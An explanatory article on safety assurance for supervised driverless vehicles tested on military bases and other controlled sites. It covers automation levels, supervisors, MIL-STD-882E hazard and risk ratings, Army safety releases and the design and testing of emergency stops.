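# Safety assurance for supervised driverless vehicles on military bases and other controlled test areas

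## What is tested, where, and under whose supervision

Developers usually test driverless vehicles in a *controlled test area* before taking them onto ordinary streets. This is a site, such as a proving ground, research campus or military base, whose owner decides who and what may enter during a test. People stand ready to stop the vehicle, and the test team records what it does. Safety assurance means planning these tests so that nobody gets hurt, then judging from the record whether the vehicle is safe enough for the next step.

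Armed forces have a reason to want such vehicles because soldiers spend many hours driving people and supplies around bases. In May 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit opened a $30 million prize contest to bring commercial driverless technology to a fleet of over 150,000 ordinary cars, vans and trucks (DIU, 2026). Five teams went on to trials at Fort Benning in Georgia and Fort Hood in Texas, according to El Cronista's *Robotaxis could be coming to US Army bases*.

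### The driving system and its level

An *automated driving system* is the hardware and software that steer, brake and accelerate the vehicle and monitor its surroundings. Cameras, radar and often lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply the data. Software detects and classifies objects and plans a manoeuvre, then motors and valves operate the steering and brakes. The passenger or a dispatcher still chooses the destination.

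The industry takes its vocabulary from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard usually called J3016. It defines levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation everywhere a person could drive). Levels 2 to 4 matter most on a test site, and they differ in who has to watch the road.

| Level | Who steers, brakes and accelerates | Who watches the road | Who copes with a failure |
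|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The system | The human driver, at all times | The human driver |
| 3 | The system | The system | A person who must respond when the system alerts them |
| 4 | The system | The system | The system, which brings the vehicle to a safe stop |

A Level 2 system is designed to detect only some objects, so the driver has to watch for the rest. A Level 3 user may look away but must stay receptive to an alert, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after giving one. Few cars have Level 3 systems. In *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), S&P Global reports that BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the 7 Series this year and expects Mercedes-Benz to drop its own from the S-Class, because of high cost and weak demand. At Level 4 anyone aboard is a passenger. Waymo's robotaxis are the familiar example, used in Božović's *If Waymo cars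 are Level 4 automation* (2026).

These roles describe the finished product, which readers of test reports can easily overlook. SAE International treats the level as a statement of the manufacturer's intent and holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify it. A Level 4 design with a test driver behind the wheel therefore remains Level 4, even though that driver has to watch the road as closely as a Level 2 driver would. The plain-language guide *Driving Automation Definitions* says that anyone expected to pay attention is still driving. In a test programme, a named person must therefore be responsible for watching the road until there is enough evidence that the system can do so as designed.

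Publicity often gets the levels wrong. When the Army took two small electric shuttles to Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020, the announcement in BUSRide's *US Ignite Selects First Transit as Autonomous Vehicle and Service Provider* credited them with "Level 5 autonomous capability" and explained this as the ability to run without a steering wheel or pedals. In J3016, Level 5 means that the system has no built-in limits of place, weather or time of day, whether or not the vehicle has a steering wheel or pedals. A shuttle designed for one army post is limited at least by place.

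### From the closed course to the open road

A *closed course* is a test track or proving ground from which the owner excludes everyone not taking part. Waymo has used one on a former air base. The only people the vehicle can hit are the test crew and the drivers of other vehicles in the test, who have all been briefed and know roughly what will happen. The test director can clear the course before a dangerous manoeuvre.

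On a *restricted site* the owner still controls who enters, but people live, work or train inside. Guards can check who people are, but not whether they will look before crossing the road. The vehicle can hit a pedestrian or cyclist, and most people on the site never agreed to be part of a test.

The best-documented example is a civilian site, Culham Science Centre in Oxfordshire, a fenced research campus with 10 km of private road and more than 2,000 users. *Building Trust in Automated Vehicles* (Staunton and Carr, 2019) describes how vehicles there gain access in stages. They begin in an area closed to pedestrians, where they must drive straight, turn at junctions, avoid an object in their path and hand over to the person aboard, in an order that the site's manager picks at random. They then move to a quiet loop of about 3 km. After at least 50 km of safe driving on the loop, and once they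 have satisfied the manager, they may use the whole site. Permission covers one combination of vehicle and software, and the developer must qualify again if either changes.

Level 4 vehicles had driven more than 15,000 km at Culham by 2019, and Staunton and Carr, whose organisation runs the site, report that people there had stopped remarking on them. This suggests that people were used to the vehicles, but it doesn't show that the vehicles were safe. People who meet the same slow vehicle every morning learn how it behaves and may give it room that a stranger would not. Local people also viewed the technology more favourably to begin with. In the site's own consultation, 81% of local stakeholders viewed automated vehicles positively, compared with 54% of the British public.

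An active military base resembles a small town more than a test track. *Військові США пересідають на безпілотні автомобілі* (РБК-Україна) quotes a base official as saying that thousands of trainees, permanent staff and soldiers move around Fort Benning every day. Families live at Fort Carson. Fort Bragg has a hospital, where the developer Forterra says it has already run a robotaxi service for soldiers. A base also has road users that few towns have, such as columns of recruits on foot and convoys of heavy vehicles. The commander can close a road for the afternoon or keep the test away from certain places more easily than a mayor could. The approved routes at Fort Benning avoid the airfield and the ammunition supply points, which removes some of the worst possible accidents but leaves the risk of hitting a person who steps off a kerb about the same.

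Any member of the public may use an *open road*, and the tester controls only the test vehicle there. Atlanta's ATL Spoke, for example, is a free shuttle that currently runs on a 2-mile route between a railway station and a walking trail. Mass Transit's *Atlanta Beltline launches ATL Spoke autonomous shuttle pilot service* describes Level 4 technology with an attendant always aboard and support from a control centre. Supervision can therefore continue after a programme leaves a fenced site. The fence and the supervisor are separate safeguards, and a programme can remove either one first.

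### The vehicles

Of the vehicles tested, passenger cars and shuttles are the most like those civilians know. They keep to paved roads, and at Fort Benning human drivers first map the approved routes. The people at risk are mostly pedestrians, other drivers and the passengers.

Driverless logistics vehicles range from tow tractors to the Army's heavy supply trucks. *Marine Depot Maintenance Command Becomes First to Field Prototype Autonomous Vehicle* (Whitley, 2025) describes a tow tractor at a Marine Corps depot in Albany, Georgia, that hauls loads around a mile-and-a-half loop, among the people who work there, in a plant with a million square feet under roof. The first self-driving prototypes of the Army's trucks are due to reach a unit by the middle of fiscal year 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*. A loaded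 truck needs more room to stop than a tow tractor and does more harm if it fails to stop, so it needs much more clear space around it, even if the two run similar software.

Off-road military vehicles are the furthest from civilian experience. Some are light carriers for troops and supplies. The Army paid three companies a total of about $15.5 million to fit commercial driving systems to its Infantry Support Vehicles (John, 2025, *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*). Others are intended for combat. In October 2026 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sent four robotic vehicles across a range at Fort Knox to find and engage simulated enemies. A DARPA adviser quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* said that the movement and detection were autonomous and that a human had to approve any shot. These vehicles come from a programme that,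 according to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026), ran its demonstrations without GPS or mapped routes.

A good record in one of these groups is weak evidence about another. A base shuttle follows a mapped road and can use any sensors its developer chooses. A combat vehicle may have no road or map, and it may also have to do without lidar because an enemy can detect the laser. "We cannot use many of the sensors," the Army roboticist Robert Sadowski said in Army Times' *Army-led hackathon awards cash to autonomous off road vehicle developers* (2022). Test results from a shuttle that uses lidar would no longer apply if the lidar were removed.

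### The supervisors

A *supervisor* is anyone whose task is to notice unsafe vehicle behaviour and intervene. This is broader than the usage in J3016, where only the driver of a Level 1 or 2 vehicle "supervises". An *intervention* is any moment when the supervisor takes over from the automated driving system or stops the vehicle.

A *safety driver* sits inside the vehicle and can take the controls at once. Culham requires one in every vehicle, and the attendant on Atlanta's shuttle must likewise "take over the wheel if necessary" (Megginson, 2026, *Atlanta launches autonomous transit shuttle service*). A safety driver can steer as well as brake and can feel the vehicle begin to swerve, but having one on board puts one more person at risk.

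An outside observer stands beside the course or follows in another vehicle, usually with an *emergency stop*, a control that halts the test vehicle without relying on the driving software. This suits vehicles with no seat and tests too dangerous for anyone to ride along. The observer may see a pedestrian whom the bodywork hides from a safety driver, but can generally only stop the vehicle, which is not always the safe choice. Similarly, some production cars park themselves while the owner stands outside holding down a button on the key, and stop when the owner lets go.

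Remote supervisors watch through cameras and act over a radio or telephone link, so how well they can supervise depends on the quality of the picture and the delay in the signal. SAE International distinguishes two remote roles that outsiders confuse. A remote driver steers or brakes in real time and can overrule the system. A remote assistant leaves all the driving to the system but gives it information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, for example by confirming that an object in the lane is an empty bag.

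A remote assistant is therefore not a supervisor. The assistant steps in only when the system requests help, and a system that has failed to detect a pedestrian will not request it. AVSC (2026), an industry safety consortium, published guidance in August on training remote assistants, but a programme that replaces the safety driver with a remote assistant has still removed a safeguard. The dispatchers at the Albany depot are in a similar position. They can start, stop and reroute the tow tractor from an office, but their stop command protects a worker only if one of them is looking at the right moment.

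### Operating conditions, residual risk and the safety case

*Operating conditions*, which the industry calls the "operational design domain", are the roads, speeds, weather, light, traffic and other circumstances in which the system is approved to operate. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that may run only inside a given military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. All the conditions must be met at once, so at dusk the vehicle is outside them even on that base.

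A level of automation means little unless the operating conditions are also stated. Airport people movers have run at Level 4 for decades, but on fixed tracks behind barriers that keep everyone out. A Level 3 car in mixed traffic and rain has a much harder task. Terrain also matters. MeriTalk's *Army Plans Up to 6 Autonomous Resupply Agreements* reports that after soldiers tried out supply robots in Hawaii in November 2026, an Army official told reporters that a system that struggles in jungle could still be useful in Europe. But good performance in Europe is not evidence that a system will work in jungle.

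*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. Suppose a base shuttle keeps to 15 mph, carries a safety driver and avoids the times when children travel to and from school. A child could still run out from behind a parked van, too close for the shuttle to stop in time. No one can eliminate that risk through engineering, so a named authority must review it and decide whether to accept it. In the US Army, a document called a *safety release* states the hazards of equipment that the Army has not yet formally adopted and the limits within which soldiers may use it.

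A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. For the shuttle, the claim might be that it is acceptably safe for carrying passengers on one route, by day, with a safety driver aboard. Braking tests, a list of hazards and the drivers' training records would support it. Without the safety driver, the claim would be much broader, and the training records would no longer support it.

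Companies now publish progress figures for this work. PlusAI, which develops self-driving trucks, reported "Safety Case Readiness" of 93.4% for the first half of 2026, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. This figure is the company's own measure of its progress, not the probability that the truck is safe, and the remaining 6.6% could be the hardest part.

### Why a quiet test may say little about the vehicle

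The approach rests on a simple bargain. The site keeps most people out of the vehicle's way and the supervisor catches its mistakes, and behind those two protections the team can gather evidence about a vehicle that nobody yet has reason to trust. The difficulty is that both protections also shape the evidence. Roughly:

*collisions with people per km = dangerous errors per km × chance that someone is in the way × chance that the supervisor fails to stop the vehicle*

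To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the vehicle makes one dangerous error every 100 km, someone is in the way one time in 50, and the supervisor misses one error in 20. The vehicle would then hit a person about once every 100,000 km. A programme of 15,000 km, the distance driven at Culham, would have about an 86% chance of finishing with nobody hurt, despite about 150 dangerous errors.

Without the supervisor, the same vehicle would hit someone every 5,000 km. If it were also moved to a street where someone is in the way one time in ten, it would hit someone every 1,000 km, with no change to its software. Multiplying the three factors assumes that they are independent, which is optimistic, because dusk can hide a pedestrian from the cameras and the safety driver at the same time.

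The team would probably record no injuries over those 15,000 km. It would log about 140 interventions, and those entries would contain nearly everything it had learned about the vehicle.

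## Listing the hazards and deciding which risks to accept

A test team learns from an intervention only after the vehicle has made the error, so before the first run the team has to list the errors that could hurt someone, add safeguards, and find an official willing to accept the remaining risk. US military programmes do this under MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012), which covers all defence equipment from design to disposal.

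A standards catalogue lists Change 1, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), as the latest edition. In a Pentagon briefing, *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) linked Change 1 to a policy on reducing harm to civilians and reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. A new edition, MIL-STD-882F, would follow only if the group recommended one and a standards council approved it. The tables below follow the 2012 text, so a programme with civilians on its routes should check them against Change 1.

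### Finding the hazards

In the standard, a *hazard* is a condition that could lead to a *mishap*, an unplanned event that causes death, injury or damage. A *causal factor* is whatever triggers the hazard. For a base shuttle, a dirty lidar is a causal factor, the shuttle continuing to move towards a soldier on foot is the hazard, and the collision is the mishap.

One hazard usually has many causes. A vehicle might hit a soldier because its lidar is dirty, its cameras don't pick out camouflage against a hedge, its planning software wrongly predicts that the soldier will wait at the kerb, or its brakes are worn. A team that logs only the dirty lidar will clean it and leave the other causes in place.

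The team looks for hazards by examining the hardware, the software, the operators, the places where the vehicle will run and the accident records of similar systems. The search covers the vehicle's whole life, including charging, towing and repair.

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) is a companion to the standard for vehicles that can run without a driver. It also covers crewed vehicles that can operate partly or wholly by themselves, so it applies to a shuttle with a safety driver. One of its examples is the danger to people who retrieve a robot from a contaminated area. On a base, a similar but far more likely hazard is that a shuttle stops for no visible reason and sets off again as a mechanic walks up to it.

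Most of the guide's advice consists of *safety precepts*, which are general goals for managers, operators and designers that leave the solution open. It also introduces the term *authorized entity* for the person or system designed to have immediate control of the vehicle, to allow for future systems with no human controller. A shuttle may have a safety driver, a dispatcher and driving software. The team should write down which of them has control in each situation, because it is a hazard if the driver and the dispatcher each believe the other is in control.

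The team enters each hazard in a *hazard tracking system*, along with its risk ratings, its safeguards, the proof that they work and the name of whoever accepted the risk. The *initial risk* is the first rating and stays fixed as a baseline. The *target risk* is the level the programme manager plans to reach. The *event risk*, which matters most to a test site, applies to one configuration of hardware and software during one test or demonstration.

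### Rating severity and probability

Severity depends on the harm that the mishap could do. The standard also has criteria for environmental damage, which the table omits.

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
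| 3 Marginal | Injury that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 4 Negligible | Injury that costs no working day | Under $100,000 |

These categories are coarse. One death and twenty deaths are both Catastrophic, while a mishap that could put one soldier in hospital for a week, with a full recovery, is only Marginal.

The team then rates how likely the mishap is and reads the risk level from a matrix. The figures in the first column are examples from an appendix.

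| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D Remote (1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E Improbable (under 1 in 1 million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
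| F Eliminated | – | – | – | – |

A hazard that can kill is rated at least Medium for as long as it exists. The team may use row F only when the hazard is no longer present, and under the standard, training, warnings or protective equipment cannot justify that rating. The Remote row covers a thousandfold range of probabilities, so chances of 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 900,000 get the same rating.

A probability also needs a denominator, such as one vehicle's life, a whole fleet or a mile of driving. Switching from "per trial" to "per mile" could lower a hazard's probability rating by several levels without making anyone safer, so the standard requires each programme to document its numerical definitions. Where there are no data, the team has to rely on verbal descriptions, such as "unlikely, but possible" for Remote, which engineers could easily interpret differently.

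### A shuttle that fails to stop for a soldier

Suppose a shuttle will drive 8,000 km around a base at 15 mph. Under the invented rates from the previous section, it makes one dangerous error every 100 km, and someone is in the way for one error in 50. Without safeguards, the shuttle would make 80 dangerous errors and hit 1.6 people on average, which gives about an 80% chance of at least one collision. A collision at that speed can kill, so the severity is Catastrophic, and the 80% chance makes the probability Frequent. Together these give a code of 1A, which is a High risk.

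The standard ranks safeguards from most to least effective, and the team may use a lower-ranked safeguard only when the higher-ranked ones are not feasible or not enough.

1. Eliminate the hazard. A lane fenced off from everyone on foot would do it, but this shuttle has to pick up passengers.
2. Change the design. The team plans the route around the barracks and builds its limits into the vehicle's map. Someone is now in the way only one time in 500. (A rule telling dispatchers to avoid the barracks would count only as a procedure.)
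3. Add an engineered device. A separate brake with its own sensor stops the shuttle in nine of every ten remaining cases.
4. Add a warning. The US Army Aberdeen Test Center's *Testing of Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV) Systems* (2008), an Army test procedure, calls for a strobe light that switches on when the vehicle is under remote or autonomous control. It helps a soldier who is looking, and the team claims no credit for it in the figures.
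5. Use signs, procedures, training or protective equipment. The team trains a safety driver, who misses one error in 20.

The safety driver fits best in the last and weakest group because, although the brake pedal is hardware, the protection comes from a trained person following a procedure. The standard advises against relying on this group alone for Catastrophic and Critical hazards, so a trial that relied only on an attentive driver to keep the shuttle from hitting a soldier would go against that advice.

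| Safeguards | Expected collisions in 8,000 km | Severity | Probability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | Catastrophic | Frequent | High |
| Safety driver only | 0.08 | Catastrophic | Probable | High |
| New route | 0.16 | Catastrophic | Frequent | High |
| New route and separate brake | 0.016 | Catastrophic | Probable | High |
| New route, separate brake and safety driver | 0.0008 | Catastrophic | Remote | Serious |

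The severity column never changes, because training makes a collision less likely but doesn't change the weight or speed of a shuttle that does hit the soldier. A lower top speed or a softer front could reduce the injury, but to claim a lower category, the team would have to show that the shuttle could no longer kill or permanently disable anyone. That is difficult when a wheel can crush a person at walking pace.

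Together, the safeguards cut the expected number of collisions by a factor of 2,000, which lowered the risk rating by one level. Lowering it to Medium would require a further reduction by a factor of roughly 800.

The bottom row again assumes that the safeguards are independent. If the driver caught only half of the errors that get past the separate brake, the expected number would be 0.008, which would make the probability Occasional and the risk High again. The standard requires the team to verify each safeguard by analysis, test, demonstration or inspection. The team can check the brake with a dummy in an afternoon, but measuring how often a driver misses a rare error takes far longer.

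### Who accepts the remaining risk

Someone with the right authority has to accept the risk before the shuttle exposes anyone to it. Under MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's acquisition instructions determine who that is. When the standard appeared in 2012, those instructions reserved High risks for a service's top acquisition official and Serious risks for the executive in charge of a group of programmes. The programme manager could accept Medium and Low risks. A programme should check the current instructions before relying on that division.

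The rating therefore determines how senior an official must approve the request, which gives a team in a hurry a reason to believe that its driver catches 19 errors in 20. As a check, a *user representative* must formally agree to every Serious or High risk. In a test, this is the command responsible for the people exposed, and the representative must be a peer in rank of the official accepting the risk. For a base shuttle, that would normally include the command whose soldiers walk along the route.

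The standard sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk. Acceptable risk is whatever the proper authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) attributes this to the trade-offs of combat, where commanders may accept an unmitigated risk to get a capability they urgently need. That reasoning hardly applies to a shuttle between the barracks and the dining hall.

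*The Army Safety and Occupational Health Program* (Department of the Army, 2023), the Army's general safety regulation, makes commanders and supervisors responsible for identifying, reducing and accepting risk. It has its own risk matrix, so one trial may receive two ratings. The log should state which matrix produced each rating.

### Software control categories

The matrix requires a probability, which the Department of Defense concedes is "difficult at best" to determine for a single software function. Engineers can count failures in thousands of identical brake valves, but most software is written for one application and does not wear out. The standard therefore classifies software by how much control it has over hazardous hardware.

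| Software control category | What the software can do | Example on a shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | Control the hardware with no assured way for anyone or anything else to detect a fault and intervene | Driving with nobody watching |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | Control the hardware, but with time for an independent safeguard to detect a fault and intervene | Driving with a safety driver who can see the danger and brake in time |
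| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | Issue commands that someone or something else must complete, with several independent backups for each hazard | Proposing to pull out, with a driver confirming and backup systems able to stop the shuttle |
| 4 Influential | Supply safety-related information that requires no action to avoid a mishap | Showing a dispatcher general route conditions |
| 5 No safety impact | Neither control hazardous hardware nor supply safety information | Playing music |

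A safety driver moves the software from category 1 to category 2 only if the driver has time to intervene. At 15 mph the shuttle covers 6.7 metres a second. If it fails to slow for a soldier standing 40 metres ahead, the driver has about six seconds before impact. If the soldier steps out 5 metres ahead, the driver has three-quarters of a second, which is too little to react and stop, so the software is in effect category 1.

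The safeguard must also be independent of the software. A supervisor who watches only a display of the objects the software has detected will not see a soldier the software has missed.

The category and the severity together determine how much checking the software needs. At the most demanding level, the programme must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. The next level down omits the code analysis. Category 2 software qualifies for this lower level if the hazard is Critical, but a Catastrophic hazard requires the full set of tasks for both categories 1 and 2. A safety driver therefore does not reduce the software checks required where the shuttle could kill someone.

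If the programme skips any of the most demanding tasks, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The programme manager then either pays for the missing work or prepares a case for accepting a High risk. This could be awkward for the Army, which wants to buy commercial driving systems, because a company may refuse to let anyone inspect its code.

### Can anyone estimate the failure rate of learned software?

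The first number in the shuttle example, one dangerous error every 100 km, was invented. Nobody can derive the true rate from the design of software that learned its behaviour from data. The rate depends on what the vehicle encounters, and it may change each time the developer retrains the software.

Learned software also weakens the standard's substitute for a probability. An inspector can read ordinary code and find the instruction that applies the brakes. But a neural network's ability to recognise a soldier is spread across a huge set of numerical weights, so reading them will not reveal that it overlooks people who are crouching. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) argues on related grounds that engineers should not treat such software as "classical" and that it needs new methods of safety analysis.

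The team can test the vehicle as a whole by driving it, counting the dangerous errors and entering their rate in the matrix. This works for errors common enough to appear during the test, and only for the conditions tested. A trial of 8,000 km can reveal an error that occurs every 100 km, but it cannot establish a rate low enough to count as Remote. The section on clean test records gives these limits.

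An appendix to the standard offers a method that counts barriers instead of using the missing number. If a software defect leaves no independent barrier against a Catastrophic or Critical mishap, the risk is High. The risk is Serious with one barrier left, Medium with two and Low with three. A barrier can be a device or a human action. The shuttle has two, a separate brake and a safety driver, so the count gives Medium, whereas the probabilities gave Serious at best.

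The main advantage of counting barriers is that it doesn't require a failure rate for the learned software. Its weakness is that it counts a tired driver the same as an alert one. The standard also gives little guidance on how good a barrier must be. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) makes a similar criticism and proposes using a civilian car-safety standard alongside the military one.

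*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, dispenses with probabilities altogether. It starts from the idea that accidents can happen when every component works as designed, because the commands passing between them are wrong for the situation. The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls the vehicle and what information each controller receives. For each command in the diagram, they look for four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the shuttle's brake command, these might be:

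| How a command can be unsafe | The shuttle and its brakes |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | A soldier is in the path and the software does not brake |
| The controller gives it when it is dangerous | The software brakes hard for a shadow with a supply truck close behind |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software brakes once the soldier is already too close |
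| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The software releases the brake when the soldier passes behind a parked van |

Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe command could come about and write a requirement to prevent it. In the parked van example, no part has failed. The sensors correctly report that nobody is visible, and the software correctly moves the vehicle off when the road is clear. A team looking only for broken parts could easily miss this case. The remedy is to require the vehicle to wait for a set time after losing sight of a person. The same method works for the human supervisor, whose commands can also come too late or stop too soon.

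STPA improves the hazard list, but it doesn't estimate how likely each hazard is, which the risk matrix requires. For example, it can show that the software might fail to brake for a crouching soldier, but not whether that happens once a week or once a decade. It also finds only the interactions that the analysts thought to include in their diagrams.

The objection is therefore correct about precise probabilities for learned software before testing, but most of the procedure is still usable. A team can still find unsafe commands, install barriers that don't fail in the same situations as the software, and test those barriers. Where the probability remains a guess, the team should give the accepting official a range that includes the worst plausible rating. For the shuttle, the team would ask the official to accept a High risk until tests of the driver and the separate brake justify a rating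 of Serious.

### The Army safety release

The programme also needs a safety release before soldiers may use the shuttle. The Army Test and Evaluation Command (ATEC) issues the release, and its subordinate Army Evaluation Center leads the evaluation. The release lists hazards and limits, and states that typical troops can use and maintain the equipment safely.

Safety verification is based on tests, inspections and safety analyses. *Safety Verification*, an older guide for applicants from the US Army Test and Evaluation Command (ATEC), lists what the command wants to know, including how the unit will use the equipment, what training the soldiers will get, how mature the design is, and what weather and terrain to expect. Much of this normally comes from a *safety assessment report*, in which the developer summarises the hazards of its own product. If the evaluators need more tests, the applicant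 pays for them.

The definition concerns troops who use or maintain the equipment, and a soldier crossing the road in front of a shuttle is doing neither. The base commander should therefore check that the release covers pedestrians as well as passengers and crew.

ATEC's commander used to sign each safety release, which covered one event and then expired. *ATEC streamlining Safety Release process to accelerate evaluation* (Sumpter, 2025) announced a faster system in December 2025. Releases can now have a distant expiry date or none, as long as the hardware and software stay the same. ATEC has delegated signing to the lowest level and removed what Sumpter, the Evaluation Center's technical director, calls restrictive language. Each release now rates every hazard with and without its safeguards, so the unit commander can weigh the risk against what the unit hopes to learn.

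The new group releases, which cover many products at once, apply only to small, unarmed commercial drones on an approved list, not to driverless ground vehicles. ATEC also waives the requirement for "some" releases, but Sumpter does not say how ATEC chooses them, or whether evaluators must first have judged the system low-risk. A shuttle programme should therefore not assume that it qualifies for a waiver.

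The case for speed is reasonable. For three recent experimentation events, the evaluators wrote more than 34 releases for small drones and counter-drone equipment, and 19 for other systems, including some ground vehicles. When an unchanged drone moves to another unit, rewriting its release takes time that evaluators could spend on something new. Soldiers who try a prototype early can also find faults while the developer can still fix them cheaply.

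The concern is that the expiry date and the named location were useful because they forced someone to reassess the risks when circumstances changed. Delegating the signature brings the decision closer to people who know the equipment, but possibly also to people with a deadline to meet. Sumpter reports no injury or incident rates from before and after the changes, so the announcement offers no evidence on whether the faster process has reduced safety.

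For driverless vehicles, the condition about software may matter most. A developer might update a shuttle every few weeks, and a release with no expiry date would then end at the next update, but only if someone told ATEC about it. A change of place is easier to miss. A shuttle could move from a dry base in Texas to a snowy one in Alaska without breaching the condition that its configuration stay the same. The commander receiving the shuttle should get written confirmation that the release covers the local routes and weather before letting soldiers aboard.

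## Keeping people out of reach: safety distances and the emergency stop

A driverless vehicle cannot hit anyone who is farther away than it can travel before it stops. Keeping people beyond that distance protects them however badly the driving software performs. The distance depends mainly on the vehicle's speed and how quickly a person or an automatic system can stop it, so a site plan starts with the emergency stop.

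Test crews have good reason to plan for a vehicle that moves without a command. The US Army Aberdeen Test Center warns in its test procedure that unmanned ground vehicles have often done this because of radio interference, mechanical failures and software faults. The procedure dates from 2008 and gives no rate, so it's a poor guide to how often a modern shuttle would do the same.

### From the button to the brakes

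A typical emergency stop uses an electrical circuit that carries current whenever the vehicle is allowed to move. The current holds the brakes off against strong springs and lets power reach the motor. Pressing the red button on board breaks the circuit, so the motor loses power and the springs apply the brakes. A cut wire or a dead battery has the same effect.

The springs matter because a loaded truck keeps rolling after it loses power, unlike most factory machines, such as a drill, which soon stop. The Aberdeen procedure therefore requires a fail-safe mechanical device to apply the brakes, in addition to the emergency stop.

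An observer outside the vehicle carries a radio transmitter with a stop button. If the transmitter sent a "stop" message only when the observer pressed the button, the vehicle would keep moving whenever the message failed to arrive, and nobody would discover the problem until they needed the stop.

In the safer design, the transmitter sends a coded "keep going" signal several times a second. If no valid signal arrives within a set time, a receiver on the vehicle opens the brake circuit, which applies the brakes. Pressing the button stops the signal, so the vehicle brakes. It also brakes if the transmitter's battery goes flat, its aerial breaks, or a hill blocks the signal.

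If the time limit for lost reception is half a second, a vehicle at 40 km/h travels 5.6 m before it begins to brake. A shorter limit reduces this distance but causes emergency stops during brief gaps in reception. Crews soon tire of these stops and may lengthen the limit without moving people farther back.

A remotely driven vehicle has another radio link for its steering and throttle, and it also needs a rule for what to do when that link is lost. The Aberdeen procedure requires it to at least stop safely. Some vehicles offer other responses, such as backing up, which might recover the signal but would endanger anyone behind the vehicle.

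The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) calls for an abort function that puts the vehicle into a "safe state", meaning one with acceptable risk for the task and surroundings. A standstill is usually safe on an empty test track but not on a railway crossing, so the team should route the vehicle away from places where stopping is dangerous.

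### Independence from the driving software

These precautions don't help if the fault that sends the vehicle off course also disables the emergency stop. The Aberdeen procedure requires a backup stop with its own power supply, separate from the onboard computers and the remote operator's controls. An independent observer must be able to use it from the command vehicle, a chase vehicle or another position.

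A design can fail this requirement in ways that are hard to see from outside. Suppose the radio receiver reports to the driving computer, which then passes the "keep going" signal to the brake circuit. If the program freezes, it may keep repeating the last signal it received, so the vehicle won't stop when the observer presses the button. The receiver should connect directly to the brake circuit, and the team should check the wiring diagram as well as the developer's description.

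### The machine-safety standards

The main standard for the stop function is ISO 13850, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015). It covers machinery in general rather than driverless vehicles in particular, but a test programme can adopt its requirements whether or not the law treats the vehicle as a machine. They include the following:

- One human action must trigger the stop.
- The stop must be available at all times and override every other function, without impairing protective functions such as fire suppression.
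- The machine must stay stopped until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not start it again.
- Stopping must not create new hazards, and nobody should have to weigh the consequences before pressing the button.

The last requirement is hard to meet on a shuttle. Braking at 5 m/s², about half the acceleration of gravity, could throw a standing passenger to the floor. Braking more gently, at 2 m/s², would add nearly 7 m to the stopping distance at 24 km/h. Requiring passengers to sit and wear belts avoids much of the conflict between stopping quickly and protecting them, and the safety driver can then press the button without thinking about the passengers.

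ISO also treats the emergency stop as an addition to other safeguards, never a substitute for them. A site therefore violates the standard if it lets spectators stand beside the track because an observer has a stop button. The button also does not count as protection against an unexpected start, so a mechanic should isolate the vehicle's power before crawling under it.

ISO 13850 refers to other standards for the engineering details. IEC 60204-1 covers electrical equipment and distinguishes an immediate power cut from a controlled stop followed by a power cut. ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 cover the design of safety-related control systems. A developer who claims that a stop "meets ISO 13850" should be able to show which of these standards they used and what reliability the stop achieved.

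### Proving that the stop works

The US Army's *Safe Operation of Mobile Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV) Systems* (2010) has the most detailed stop tests. It covers remotely controlled vehicles and explicitly excludes autonomous ones, but its stop tests also suit autonomous vehicles because an independent stop does not use the driving software. For any vehicle that could injure or kill, the team must verify the independent stop before any other test or training.

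To test the emergency stop, the team lists every way of shutting down the vehicle that does not rely on its own data link. With the vehicle restrained or confined, they run its wheels as if it were taking a slow, wide bend. They then trigger one of the stops, record the result and repeat the test for each of the others.

A laboratory test shows how the vehicle behaves as the radio signal fades and returns. Technicians connect the remote controls to the vehicle by cable and insert a device that weakens the signal in steps. They run the confined vehicle through a set of manoeuvres until the link fails, then leave it for at least three minutes in case it does something undocumented. They then strengthen the signal gradually until the link returns, because a vehicle that resumes its last command could drive into someone who has walked up to it.

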